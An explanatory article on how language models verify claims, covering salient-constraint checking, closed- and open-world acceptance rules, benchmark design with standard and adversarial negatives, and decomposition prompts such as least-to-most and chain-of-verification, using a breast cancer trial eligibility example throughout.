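# Asking language models to list every subclaim before judging a claim: how it works and where it falls short

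## How a model can approve a claim without checking all of it

Claim verification means deciding whether a given body of evidence supports a statement. Large language models now do this for news stories, scientific papers, program code and the output of other AI systems. A model can get it wrong by checking only the most conspicuous part of the statement and accepting the rest because the evidence supports that part. A common remedy is a *decomposition prompt*, which tells the model to list everything the statement asserts, check each item, and only then give a verdict.

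One breast cancer trial is open only to Japanese women with confirmed invasive breast cancer, a primary tumour larger than 2 cm, a positive test for HER2 (a protein that some breast tumours produce in excess) and no earlier treatment for the disease. In *When Verification Fails*, Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a false statement about this trial to test whether other models would catch the error. The model wrote that women with HER2-positive invasive breast cancer and a tumour over 2 cm may enrol whatever their geographic or ethnic background. The description of the tumours is correct, but the part about background contradicts a single line of the criteria, which restricts the trial to Japanese women. The trial record came from a collection that Jullien, Valentino and colleagues described in *NLI4CT* (2023).

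The statement is a *claim*, something a human or machine judge must weigh against given evidence. A *constraint* is a condition that must hold for the claim to be true. This claim has at least four: the trial is for invasive breast cancer, the cancer is HER2-positive, the tumour exceeds 2 cm, and women of any background may enrol. A *subclaim* is a constraint written as a sentence that someone can check on its own. A claim is *supported* if the evidence supports all its constraints and *unsupported* otherwise; Liu and colleagues call these feasible and infeasible. Accepting an unsupported claim is a *false acceptance*, and rejecting a supported one is a *false rejection*.

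### What it takes to accept and to reject

Under the *closed-world rule*, a judge accepts a claim only if the evidence supports every constraint. In Liu and colleagues' formula, this means that each constraint has one or more pieces of evidence that together entail it. The name comes from logic and database research, where a closed world is one whose records are complete, so anything they omit counts as false. Under the *open-world rule*, a judge rejects a claim only if one or more pieces of evidence together entail that the claim is false, and accepts it otherwise.

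The claim about the trial fails under both rules, because the line about Japanese women contradicts it. The rules give different results when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts part of a claim. Suppose a claim gave the tumour criteria correctly and added that the trial took place in three hospitals, but the record had no mention of hospitals. The closed-world rule would reject this claim and the open-world rule would accept it.

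Fact-checking systems often lean towards the closed-world approach. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) places the burden of proof on the scientific claim, so a claim that lacks supporting evidence gets the same label as one that the evidence contradicts. The label means that nothing warrants accepting the claim, which is weaker than saying that the claim is false. A separate "uncertain" label covers evidence that bears on the claim without settling it. This kind of strictness can lead a model to reject true claims. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a small model to verify claims, and it rejected a true statement about the 1,000 Genomes Project because the document did not give the number of genomes. Such overcautious rejections made up 41.4% of the model's errors on scientific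 claims.

Rejecting a claim under the closed-world rule takes less work than accepting it. A judge can reject the claim after finding one constraint that is unsupported or contradicted. Accepting it requires a *universal check*, in which the judge examines every constraint and finds support for each. In the trial example, a judge who has confirmed three of the four constraints has no grounds for accepting the claim, because the fourth is still unchecked. The open-world rule offers less protection against stopping early, since a judge accepts the claim whether they abandon the search for contradictions or complete it without finding any.

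Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, show how little a partial check can establish. They consider a document of *n* claims, *f* of them false, and a reviewer who checks *b* claims at random and passes the document if all of these are sound. The probability that a flawed document passes is the number of ways to choose *b* claims from the *n* − *f* sound ones, divided by the number of ways to choose *b* from all *n*. With 40 claims, 2 of them false, and 5 checks, that probability is about 76%. If half of all documents are sound, a pass raises the probability that a document is sound from 50% to only 57%.

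Padding a document with more claims makes a pass even weaker evidence that the document is sound. In their simulations, with two false claims per flawed document and five checks, going from 10 claims to 80 raised the pass rate of flawed documents from 22% to 88% and lowered the probability that a passed document was sound from 82% to 53%. Keeping that probability at 80% or more takes 5 checks for 10 claims and 40 for 80. The same arithmetic applies to the constraints inside one claim if the judge picks them at random and gets every check right.

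### Checking only the conspicuous part

Liu and colleagues propose that language models tend towards *salient-constraint checking*, which means judging a whole claim by its most salient constraint alone. They define a constraint's salience as how directly the evidence addresses it, without combining separate pieces. In practice, the most salient constraint is the claim's main assertion, when a single passage can confirm it. The procedure accepts the claim if one piece of evidence entails that constraint and rejects the claim otherwise. Like the closed-world rule, it requires positive support, but only for one constraint.

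A model that applies this procedure to the trial finds the tumour criteria almost word for word in the record and accepts the claim. The example also shows that the definition is imprecise. The restriction to Japanese women is also a single plain line in the record, so the evidence covers it as directly as it covers tumour size. If a model overlooks the restriction, the more likely reason is that the tumour criteria take up most of the claim.

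Other constraints are easy to miss because no single piece of evidence settles them. These *relational constraints* concern how several facts fit together: their scope or order, a cause, or a comparison. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, a chart shows an image-recognition model clearly beating a baseline at one level of noise. A claim that it does so at most noise levels contains a relational constraint, and a judge has to read the whole chart to test it.

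Some systems' instructions come close to telling the model to approve a claim without checking all of it. The prompt in *ClaimCheck* (2025), a fact-checking system for small models, allows the verdict "supported" when the "main point is well-evidenced", even if some details lack confirmation. The last step in *CoVer* (2026) checks whether the evidence validates the claim's "central proposition", although it also discards evidence about a different entity, time or scope. This may be sensible for a loosely worded rumour, but it is riskier for eligibility criteria, where one subordinate phrase determines who may enrol.

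### Why ordinary benchmarks do not reveal the shortcut

Researchers measure verification with benchmarks, which are collections of claims with known correct verdicts. Benchmark builders usually make the false claims by editing true ones. For *SCITAB*, a benchmark on scientific tables, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2023) prompted a language model to give each true claim "the opposite meaning with minimum edits". For *SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), experts inserted factual errors into true statements about papers' text, tables and charts. A *standard negative* is an unsupported claim made by altering the conspicuous part of a true one, such as a number or a name.

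In a standard negative for the trial, the claim requires a tumour over 5 cm. A judge who carries out the universal check goes through all the constraints, finds that the record contradicts the size, and rejects the claim. A salient-constraint checker checks only the size and also rejects it. Both accept the original, correct claim. Liu and colleagues prove that if the one false constraint is always the most salient one, the two procedures return the same verdict on every claim, supported or not. Their scores are then identical, so a high score is no evidence that a model checked any other constraint.

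The same ambiguity affects results that might look rigorous. On claims from SciVer, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rejected 92.5% of the standard negatives but accepted only 55.9% of the supported claims. A strict closed-world judge would produce such figures if it had trouble finding some of the support, and so would a salient-constraint checker that rejects a claim whenever it is unsure about the one constraint it checks.

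Liu and colleagues do not count how many standard negatives satisfy the proof's premise, but other work suggests that many do. Lu and colleagues sampled 100 refuted claims from SciFact, an earlier benchmark, and found that 85 merely added a negation such as "not". *SciClaimEval* (Ho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares six earlier benchmarks built on scientific tables and figures, five of which made their false claims by modifying claims. Ho and colleagues say this invites shortcuts, and they instead altered the evidence, for example by changing a table cell. This removes giveaways in the wording, but the claim's main assertion may still depend on the altered cell.

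Rao and Callison-Burch, who also co-wrote *When Verification Fails*, had GPT-4o-mini reason through claims from nine datasets. Matching the claim to a passage of text was by far the most common strategy, and step-by-step checking appeared in no more than about 0.9% of cases in any dataset. However, they kept only the cases GPT-4o-mini judged correctly, which probably removed some of the harder ones.

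Some standard negatives can reveal skipped checks. Jullien and colleagues asked their annotators for statements that readers could verify only by understanding several rows of a trial record. Of 60 refuted claims that Lu and colleagues examined in their own benchmark, 10% were partially right. Another 41.7% contained a wrong calculation, but where the calculation is the claim's main point, catching the error doesn't show that a model checked the rest. Overall, standard negatives still seem to reveal skipped checks poorly.

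### Where the verdicts diverge

The procedures give different results when the obvious constraint holds and a less obvious one fails. An unsupported claim of this kind is called an *adversarial negative*. One example is the claim that women of any background may enrol.

| Claim about the trial | Closed-world rule | Open-world rule | Salient-constraint checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients need a HER2-positive tumour over 2 cm | Accept | Accept | Accept |
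| Patients need a HER2-positive tumour over 5 cm | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| Tumour criteria correct; women of any background may enrol | Reject | Reject | Accept |
| Tumour criteria correct; three hospitals took part (record silent) | Reject | Accept | Accept |

Checking one constraint in four at random would catch the false statement about enrolment a quarter of the time, while always checking only the tumour criteria would never catch it.

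Liu and colleagues treat a lower score on adversarial negatives than on standard negatives as the sign of salient-constraint checking, and all eight commercial models they tested scored lower on the adversarial ones. But a model could also score lower because it checked every constraint and misjudged the false one, which is plausible when that constraint is relational. The lower score alone doesn't show whether a model skipped a check or got it wrong, and listing subclaims addresses only skipped checks.

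### Where such judgments matter, and the proposed remedy

Adversarial negatives, which are false claims designed to look true, resemble claims that circulate in public. Each claim in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), a study of scientific fact-checking, cites a real paper but overstates, generalises or misinterprets its findings. A judge who confirms only the obvious parts, that the paper exists and covers the right topic, has not checked whether the claim matches its findings.

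In software, the question is whether code meets all its requirements. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reported that OpenAI's automated reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. OpenAI also uses the reviewer to oversee code written by AI systems. Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating a review that finds no problems as a guarantee of safety.

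People who use models to grade other models' work sometimes choose a format in which every part must pass. In *CXBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents, a model judge works through a checklist, and one failed item fails the judge's whole part of the assessment. The grading prompt in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) tells the judge to mark a criterion "no" if an answer only partially addresses it.

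A decomposition prompt applies the same format to claims that come without a checklist. The version Liu and colleagues tested tells the model to break the claim into minimal subclaims, check that the evidence fully supports each, and accept the claim only if all of them pass. They write that this step ensures that the universal check "is actually carried out", but the model can still leave the subclaim about women's backgrounds off its list, or write "supported" beside it without consulting the record. Some systems therefore use *separate checking*, in which the model answers each subclaim in a separate call that doesn't include the other answers.

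A model may also fail to check a claim that it is able to check. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) tested twelve models on proposed solutions to logical formulas that broke the formulas' constraints. Eleven of the models rejected at least 90% of the solutions when asked to check them, but all twelve adopted at least 93% when asked to use them.

Better results on false claims can also be misleading. Every judge has a *decision threshold*, the amount of support it requires before accepting a claim. Raising the threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. A judge's errors can be lopsided. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) reports that when GPT-4o was asked simply whether a program met its requirements, it accepted 2.4% of the faulty programs in one benchmark and rejected 26.2% of the correct ones. A prompt that only made this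 judge stricter would catch a few more faulty programs without making it better at telling them from correct ones. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the decomposition prompt's gains on adversarial negatives did come with more rejections of supported claims.

The case for the remedy therefore depends on whether asking for a list ensures that the model checks every item, and whether checking every item catches the false claim. In the trial example, the model first has to write down that women of any background may enrol, and then notice that this conflicts with the line about Japanese women.

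## Prompts that break a problem into parts, and what they achieved

The decomposition prompt for claims developed from methods for answering questions. Liu and colleagues included it because a model may not list a claim's constraints unless told to, even when the prompt demands support for every part. They cite two earlier methods, least-to-most prompting and chain-of-verification. Both brought large gains on some tasks, but those gains were on models now several generations old.

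### Solving subproblems in order

In *least-to-most prompting*, the model first splits a problem into a list of simpler subproblems that ends with the original problem. It then solves them in order, using the earlier answers. For example, suppose Elsa has five apples, Anna has two more than Elsa, and the problem is to find how many they have together. The first subproblem is how many Anna has. The model answers seven, then uses that to get the total of twelve. A few worked examples in the prompt show the model what to do, so the method needs no training.

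Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022), in *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared least-to-most prompting, which first breaks a problem into parts, with *chain-of-thought prompting*, where the worked examples show step-by-step reasoning without that breakdown. Their main model was code-davinci-002, from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. One task was to join the last letters of a list of words, so that "think, machine, learning" gives "keg". The worked examples had two and three words, while the test lists had four to twelve. The least-to-most examples showed how to solve "think, machine" first and then add one letter to the result. The chain-of-thought examples built each answer from scratch.

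| Words in the list | Chain-of-thought | Least-to-most |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84.2% | 94.0% |
| 6 | 69.2% | 88.4% |
| 8 | 50.2% | 83.0% |
| 10 | 39.8% | 76.4% |
| 12 | 31.8% | 74.0% |

The advantage grows with the length of the list. Even with eight examples instead of two, a chain-of-thought prompt reached only 38.4% on twelve-word lists.

The gain was even larger on SCAN, a benchmark in which a model translates commands such as "look thrice after jump" into sequences of actions. On the hardest version, where the test sequences are longer than the training ones, least-to-most prompting scored 99.7% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 16.2%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, least-to-most prompting scored only slightly higher than chain-of-thought prompting, 62.39% compared with 60.87%. Most of that gain came from problems that need at least five steps, where accuracy rose from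 39.07% to 45.23%, while accuracy on two-step problems fell slightly.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how hard it is to find the subproblems. A word list is easy to cut into shorter lists, and the model did so without error. With a word problem, most of the difficulty is in splitting it correctly. When a person wrote the breakdown by hand, the model could solve almost all the GSM8K problems it had failed. The GSM8K prompt also had the model split and solve each problem in a single pass, with one worked example, which may have hurt its results. Such prompts also transfer poorly between subjects. A model shown how to split word problems does not learn from those examples how to split a question like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?"

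### Right parts, wrong whole

Breaking a question into parts helps most when a model can answer the parts but not the whole. In 2022, Press and colleagues found that GPT-3 models often had this problem with questions that required two facts, and they called it the *compositionality gap*. Their remedy, *self-ask*, has the model write and answer follow-up questions before it answers the original one.

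The gap has since narrowed but not closed. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) measured how often a model that gets both steps of a question right separately gets the combined question wrong. One of their tasks goes from a book's title to its author and then to the author's year of birth. Across four tasks, the gap fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, with no improvement between the 70-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions.

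The gap was smaller for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation. For DeepSeek's models, it was 41% without reasoning and 31% with it. These results are consistent with reasoning models doing something like self-ask without being prompted to, but Khandelwal and Pavlick caution that o4-mini's design is secret and that its improvement may have other causes.

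*AgentCoMa* (2025) tested questions that combine a commonsense step with a mathematical one. Models solved both steps about 80% of the time when given them separately, but solved the combined question only 51% of the time. The gap was as large for reasoning models as for others.

### Checking an answer that already exists

*Chain-of-verification* is closer to claim verification because it starts from a finished text. The model drafts an answer, plans questions that would expose mistakes, answers them, and then revises the draft. In one example, ChatGPT listed Hillary Clinton among politicians born in New York. When asked where she was born, it answered Chicago, and it left her off the final list.

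Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tried several ways of having a model answer verification questions about its draft. In the joint version, the model plans and answers the questions in a single prompt that includes the draft. In the two-step version, it answers them in a second prompt that leaves out the draft. The factored version, a form of separate checking, gives each question its own prompt. Factor+revise adds prompts that compare each answer with the draft. The model was Llama 65B, which had no documents to consult.

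| Method | Correct items, Wikidata lists | Correct items, Wikipedia category lists | Factual accuracy score, biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9 |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8 |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not reported |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7 |
| Factor+revise | not reported | not reported | 71.4 |

Hiding the draft helps because language models tend to repeat text in their context, including their own mistakes. The model could often answer correctly about facts its draft got wrong. Only about 17% of the names in its Wikidata lists were correct, but it answered about 70% of the individual verification questions correctly. On the lists, the two-step version did about as well as the factored one, so hiding the draft seems to matter more than separating the questions.

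The method also removed correct items. On the Wikidata lists, the two-step version cut the average number of wrong names per answer from 2.95 to 0.68, but the average number of correct names also fell, from 0.59 to 0.38. Dhuliawala and colleagues call this loss relatively small, though it is more than a third of the correct names. The loss was slight on the category lists.

The form of the question also mattered when each question had a separate prompt. With open questions such as "Where was she born?", 22% of the items were correct, compared with 19% for yes/no questions. The joint version scored 15% with either kind. ChatGPT tended to agree with a statement put to it as a yes/no question, whether or not it was true. This is awkward for claim verification because a subclaim is already a statement that the model can simply agree with.

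Of these methods, *answer-based claim decomposition* comes closest to listing subclaims. In *Mastering the ABCDs of Complex Questions*, Balepur, Huang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 turn a question into true-or-false statements that the right answer must satisfy. The model first writes separate statements about the answer, then adds a shared label to those that mention the same thing. Without the labels, the test would be too lenient. If three statements each mention a play, an answer could satisfy them with three different plays.

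The model also answers the question, inserts its answer into the statements, and judges each one in a separate call. One question asked which American actress, born on December 4, 1964, starred in the film *Chaplin*. GPT-3.5 answered Robert Downey Jr. It then correctly rejected the statement that he is an American actress, but accepted the statement that he was born on December 4, 1964. When Balepur and colleagues asked it an open-ended question about when he was born, it gave the right date.

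GPT-3.5 judged a larger share of the criteria true, on average, for correct answers than for wrong ones. The shares were 89% and 58% on TriviaQA, and 61% and 49% on a harder set of quiz questions.

Given these averages, a rule that requires every criterion to pass would have rejected at least 39% of the correct answers to the hard questions and at least 11% of those on TriviaQA. Correct answers to the hard questions satisfied 61% of their criteria on average, so at most 61% of these answers could have satisfied every criterion. A model with the evidence in front of it should do better than GPT-3.5 did from memory, but errors in single checks still add up under such a rule.

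The checks were also poor at distinguishing a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Balepur and colleagues scored the true answer and the model's own answer against the same criteria for 35 TriviaQA questions, roughly the number the model had got wrong. The true answer scored higher on 6 questions, lower on 8 and the same on 21.

### Whether newer models still gain

Many current models reason at length without being told to, so an instruction to break a problem down may add little. Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, tested this on nine models and six sets of questions that each require several facts. They checked every breakdown by hand and gave it to the model, so a bad breakdown cannot explain the results. The model answered the subquestions either in one call or in a series of calls that left out the original question.

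Models of up to about 70 billion parameters mostly became more accurate, sometimes by more than 25 percentage points, but GPT-5.1 did not. With all the subquestions in one call, its accuracy changed by −1.2 to +3.2 points, depending on the question set. With separate calls, the change was −7.8 to +2.4 points, and accuracy was lower than with the single call on all six sets. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash also gained little.

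Madhwal and colleagues suggest that the strongest models already carry out the necessary steps internally. This seems plausible, although GPT-5.1 answered only 53.9% of the questions in the hardest set correctly. Some of the remaining errors probably came from missing facts, which breaking a question into parts cannot supply. In claim verification, the evidence is in the prompt, so a model may gain more from being told to look at all of it.

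The best recent evidence in favour of listing comes from mathematics. In *Constraint-First Reasoning*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) have the model first list the conditions any valid answer must meet, such as being a whole number or a remainder after division by 1,000. The model then solves the problem, checking its work against the list after each major step. A simple text filter applies the method only to problems whose wording suggests such constraints. Average accuracy on four sets of competition problems rose for all four models tested, by between 2.9 and 8.5 points.

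DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a strong reasoning model, gained the most, and Ma and colleagues compared several simpler prompts on it. Averaged over three years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model scored 85.0% with ordinary reasoning and 93.3% with the full method. It scored 90.0% when the prompt only asked it to list the constraints first, and 90.9% when the prompt made it reason for longer with no list. Much of the gain may therefore come from extra reasoning.

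A version that used the method on every problem, without the filter, scored only 89.6%. The filter lets through 83 of the 90 AIME problems, so the two versions treat only seven problems differently, and chance probably accounts for part of the gap. On OlympiadBench, a larger set with more varied kinds of answer, the filtered method raised accuracy only slightly, from 90.66% to 91.14%.

The method did fix one kind of mistake. Ma and colleagues examined the problems that a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, got right only with the method, and found that most of the original errors were failures to meet a stated requirement. For example, the model had found a plausible result but had not taken the remainder, as the problem required. Overlooking a phrase in a claim is a similar mistake.

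A general instruction to split a problem may not be enough for weaker models. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on 354 mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. The model solved 96 unaided and 96 with a generic decomposition prompt. It solved 123 when given a list of steps that GPT-5.4 had written for the specific problem, and 78 when given a list meant for a different problem. As with GSM8K, the improvement came from having the right breakdown.

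The survey *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar pattern for written-out reasoning in general. It cites a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers in which direct answers did about as well as written-out reasoning in several settings. The survey suggests that writing out the reasoning helps most on tasks with a strong compositional or symbolic structure.

### The five prompts for judging claims

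Liu and colleagues compared five prompts that ask one model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, whether a claim is feasible or infeasible given the evidence.

| Prompt | What it tells the model | What it is meant to enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Use the evidence to decide whether the claim is supported | No particular rule |
| Open-world | As the baseline, but "do not reject a claim based on missing evidence alone" | Rejection requires a contradiction |
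| Closed-world | Accept "only if all parts of the claim are explicitly supported"; missing support counts against the claim | Acceptance requires support for every part |
| Decomposition, open-world | List the subclaims, fail those that the evidence explicitly contradicts, and reject the claim if any fails | The search for contradictions covers every part |
| Decomposition, closed-world | List the subclaims, fail those without full support, and accept the claim only if all pass | The model carries out the universal check |

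Both decomposition prompts start with the same step: "Break the claim into minimal subclaims required for it to hold." Asking for minimal subclaims should keep the model from combining several conditions into one item and checking only the most obvious. The second step applies the same standard to each item, so a minor condition gets as much scrutiny as the main assertion. The third step derives the verdict from the items, which should keep strong support for one part from offsetting a failure in another.

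The closed-world prompt already requires support for every part of the claim. Its decomposition version adds little except a written list of those parts, so comparing the two nearly isolates the effect of listing them.

The decomposition prompts lack several features that helped in the older work. They contain no worked examples, which least-to-most prompting relies on. They do everything in one call, like joint chain-of-verification, the weakest version of that method. The required output is the list of subclaims, a brief reason and the verdict, with no place to record the result for each subclaim, so a model can follow the format without showing that it checked every item.

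### When the error is in the combination

In the tasks where decomposition worked best, a known procedure combines the partial answers into the full answer. The last-letter task adds a letter at each step, SCAN joins and repeats actions, and a list of politicians is correct if every name on it is correct. The decomposition prompt's rule is just as simple: every subclaim must pass. The rule is sound as long as the list includes every constraint and the model judges each one correctly.

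Relational constraints make both conditions harder to meet. A language model judging the claim that an image-recognition model clearly beats a baseline at most noise levels might list three subclaims: the chart compares the two models, the image-recognition model is well ahead at noise level 3, and it is well ahead at most levels. The first two subclaims are true and easy to confirm. The third is false, but it nearly repeats the original claim, so listing it doesn't make it easier to judge. If the language model leaves it out, every subclaim on the list is true even though the original claim is false.

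Even the older successes included errors in combining the parts. Least-to-most prompting failed on only 13 commands in the SCAN test, and in 7 of them the model treated "after" as "and". In the example Zhou and colleagues give, it translated both halves of the command correctly but put them in the wrong order. In the last-letter task, most of the remaining errors came from dropping or adding a letter while joining the pieces.

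Wang and colleagues found the same weakness in newer models. They gave six models the list of steps for each problem, along with the correct answer to every step except the last, which combines the others. Even with this help, each model never solved the whole problem in 33–48% of cases, depending on the model, despite being able to solve every listed step separately. Excluding likely grading errors lowers the range to 24–37%. The rate for ordinary problems is probably lower, because Wang and colleagues had selected problems that one of the models failed as a whole after solving the steps.

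Other hidden errors stand on their own, such as the false statement in the breast cancer example about who may enrol. If a model merely overlooked that statement, listing the subclaims could well fix the mistake, much as listing constraints did in the mathematics problems.

How well a model handles relational constraints depends heavily on what the list contains. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied systems that solve mathematics problems in several calls. In one system, the first call lists the quantities in the problem, and each later call sees only the output of the call before it. Google's gemma-3-12B solved 15.0% of the problems with this system, 55.5% when every call could also see the original problem, and 79.5% in a single call. With a decomposition prompt, the model can see the claim and the evidence throughout, so it should avoid most of this loss.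 Checking subclaims in separate calls could cause the same loss if each call receives only a subclaim.

Bu and colleagues reduced the loss in a three-call system by telling the model to include "every relationship stated between" the quantities in its list. This cut gemma-3-12B's loss from 36.5 points to 7.0, and the loss fell for all nine models they tested on the same benchmark. In their prompt, Liu and colleagues ask only for minimal subclaims and do not mention the relationships between them.

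## Writing a complete list of subclaims

The decomposition prompt first asks the model to list the claim's subclaims, and the model will not check a constraint that it leaves off. It may therefore accept a false claim because a constraint is missing, or reject a true one because the list includes something the claim doesn't assert.

The false claim about the breast cancer trial shows how easily a constraint can go missing. A model might write either of these lists:

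| Short list | Full list |
|---|---|
| The trial is for invasive breast cancer | The trial is for invasive breast cancer |
| The cancer must be HER2-positive | The cancer must be HER2-positive |
| The tumour must be larger than 2 cm | The tumour must be larger than 2 cm |
| | Women may enrol regardless of their geographic or ethnic background |

The trial record supports all three items on the short list, so the model accepts the claim. With the full list, it at least has to compare the last item with the line about Japanese women. The short list looks reasonable because its items are all accurate and together cover the medical content. The phrase about background contains no number or medical term, so a model extracting facts could easily treat it as an aside.

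### How finely to split

Liu and colleagues ask for "minimal" subclaims in their prompt but don't define the word. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) compared six methods of splitting the same biographies, written by 12 language models, into subclaims. The average number of subclaims per biography that the original sentences support, called *DecompScore*, ranged from 20.0 to 42.3 across the six methods.

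The highest-scoring prompt included worked examples that Wanner and colleagues had split into subclaims by hand, following Bertrand Russell's theory of logical atomism. Each subclaim gives one property of a thing or one relation between two things. Two other prompts shared a different set of examples but had different instructions. Both scored about 32 and split one test sentence identically, so the examples seem to matter more than the wording of the instructions. Liu and colleagues' prompt has no examples, so the model's default behavior probably determines how finely it splits claims.

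A high DecompScore doesn't guarantee a complete list. Wanner and colleagues also split two sentences by hand, and every method missed some of the subclaims they wrote. Some of these gaps are harmless. For example, no method listed Alfred Hitchcock's death as a separate subclaim, but a subclaim that gives the date of his death already implies it.

Splitting also has no natural end. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban", which contains a claim about each state but could be split further, down to "California exists". When every item must pass, a sensible place to stop is where each item could be false while the others are true. One state could have a ban without the other, so those two claims belong in separate items.

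Finer splitting can make verdicts worse. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) tested systems that search for evidence on each subclaim, score the subclaim, and combine the scores. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of a system's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims. On claims from Wikipedia, the finest splitting method raised balanced accuracy from 54.8% to 56.9% with a weak checker, AlignScore, but lowered it from 80.0% to 71.1% with a stronger one, MiniCheck.

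The effect of splitting also depended on the length of the text. Hu and colleagues built texts of one to nine sentences from chatbot answers and had GPT-4o split each text into a fixed number of subclaims. They scored the verdicts with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine subclaims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 without splitting to 0.86 with three or four subclaims, then fell to 0.79 with nine.

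They explain this as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Without splitting, performance is *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*ᵣ), where *k*ₒ is the complexity of the original text and *e*ᵣ is the chance of an error in finding evidence. With splitting, it is *A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*_d) × (1 − *E*ᵣ), where *k*_d is the lower complexity of the subclaims, *E*_d is the error from splitting, and *E*ᵣ is the error that builds up over several searches. Splitting helps when the accuracy gained by checking simpler subclaims outweighs the added errors. A weak checker gains more because its accuracy falls faster as text becomes more complex.

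Hu and colleagues did not measure the two kinds of error separately. Liu and colleagues put the evidence in the prompt, so the model made no searches. Splitting the claim should therefore have caused fewer errors, though errors in the list itself would remain.

Splitting too little also causes errors. Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tested DyDecomp, a system that split long chatbot answers into only about 1.7 subclaims each. It recognised 94% of the supported answers but only 8% of the unsupported ones. Unsupported answers usually mix true and false statements, and a subclaim that covers several statements can hide the false ones.

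### How much context each item needs

An item can lose its meaning when a model separates it from the surrounding text. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a text about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, that mentions a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. An item that gives only her name could match evidence about a different Ann Jansson.

Gunjal and Durrett propose that each item should be a *molecular fact*, which meets two criteria. *Decontextuality* means that the item, read alone, keeps the meaning it had in the original text. *Minimality* means that it adds as little as possible to achieve this. Among the wordings that preserve the meaning, the best is the one that the most documents would support. "Swedish footballer" is a good addition by this standard, but a date of birth is not, because many documents about Jansson would leave it out.

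The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and relied on a document about the right person.

| Form of each item | Accuracy, all claims | Accuracy, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|
| No added context | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| Context added by a simple prompt | 76.2% | 33.6% |
| Molecular facts | 74.7% | 38.8% |

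The simple prompt had the highest overall accuracy, but in a review of 25 claims, Gunjal and Durrett found unnecessary detail in 56% of its items, compared with 24% of the molecular facts.

If a claim passes only when all its subclaims pass, listing extra details from the claim does little harm, because the model must check them anyway. It is riskier for the model to add details from memory, because a true claim could fail because of a detail it doesn't contain.

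The order of splitting a sentence and adding context also matters. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) uses a made-up biography that calls Quentin Tarantino one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema. Splitting this sentence gives three items: Tarantino was a director, he worked in 1930s cinema, and he was highly influential. Only the item about 1930s cinema is false. If a model then adds context to each item, the 1930s appear in all three, so all three are judged false. If it adds context before splitting, it repeats background facts, such as Tarantino being an American filmmaker, in the lists for several sentences.

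They solve this by writing each item twice, once in short form and once with context. The checker sees both but judges only the short form. On the same biographies, the share of items that passed ranged from 33% to 62%, depending on how the models split the text, added context and checked the items. This range shows how much the method matters, but not which result is most accurate. Under the all-must-pass rule, the sentence about Tarantino fails whichever step comes first, and the order affects only how precisely the list locates the mistake.

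With separate checking, an item such as "It must be larger than 2 cm" is useless unless the call also includes the claim.

### How lists go wrong

Hu and colleagues examined cases where a system gave the right verdict on the whole text but the wrong one after splitting it. They sorted the causes into four kinds of error, which the examples below illustrate using the breast cancer trial.

| Error | Example | Likely effect |
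|---|---|---|
| Omission | No item about women's backgrounds | The model accepts a false claim |
| Ambiguity | "It must be larger than 2 cm" | The model may check the wrong thing |
| Over-decomposition | "Tumours have a size" | Extra checks give more chances for a mistake |
| Altered meaning | "Patients need a HER2-positive tumour over 2 cm" becomes "Anyone with such a tumour may enrol" | The model rejects a true claim |

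The last example turns a requirement for enrolment into a guarantee of it. This small change in wording makes the statement false because the trial has other requirements.

A list of subclaims can leave out relationships between facts, such as a cause or a contrast, as well as facts themselves. The kind of error depends on what a method is designed to extract. FActScore, which splits text into the smallest possible facts, often split text too finely. VeriScore, which extracts only statements that someone could verify, tended to omit context. In one text about a Russian fighter aircraft, VeriScore left out an entire sentence about what the aircraft's success would depend on.

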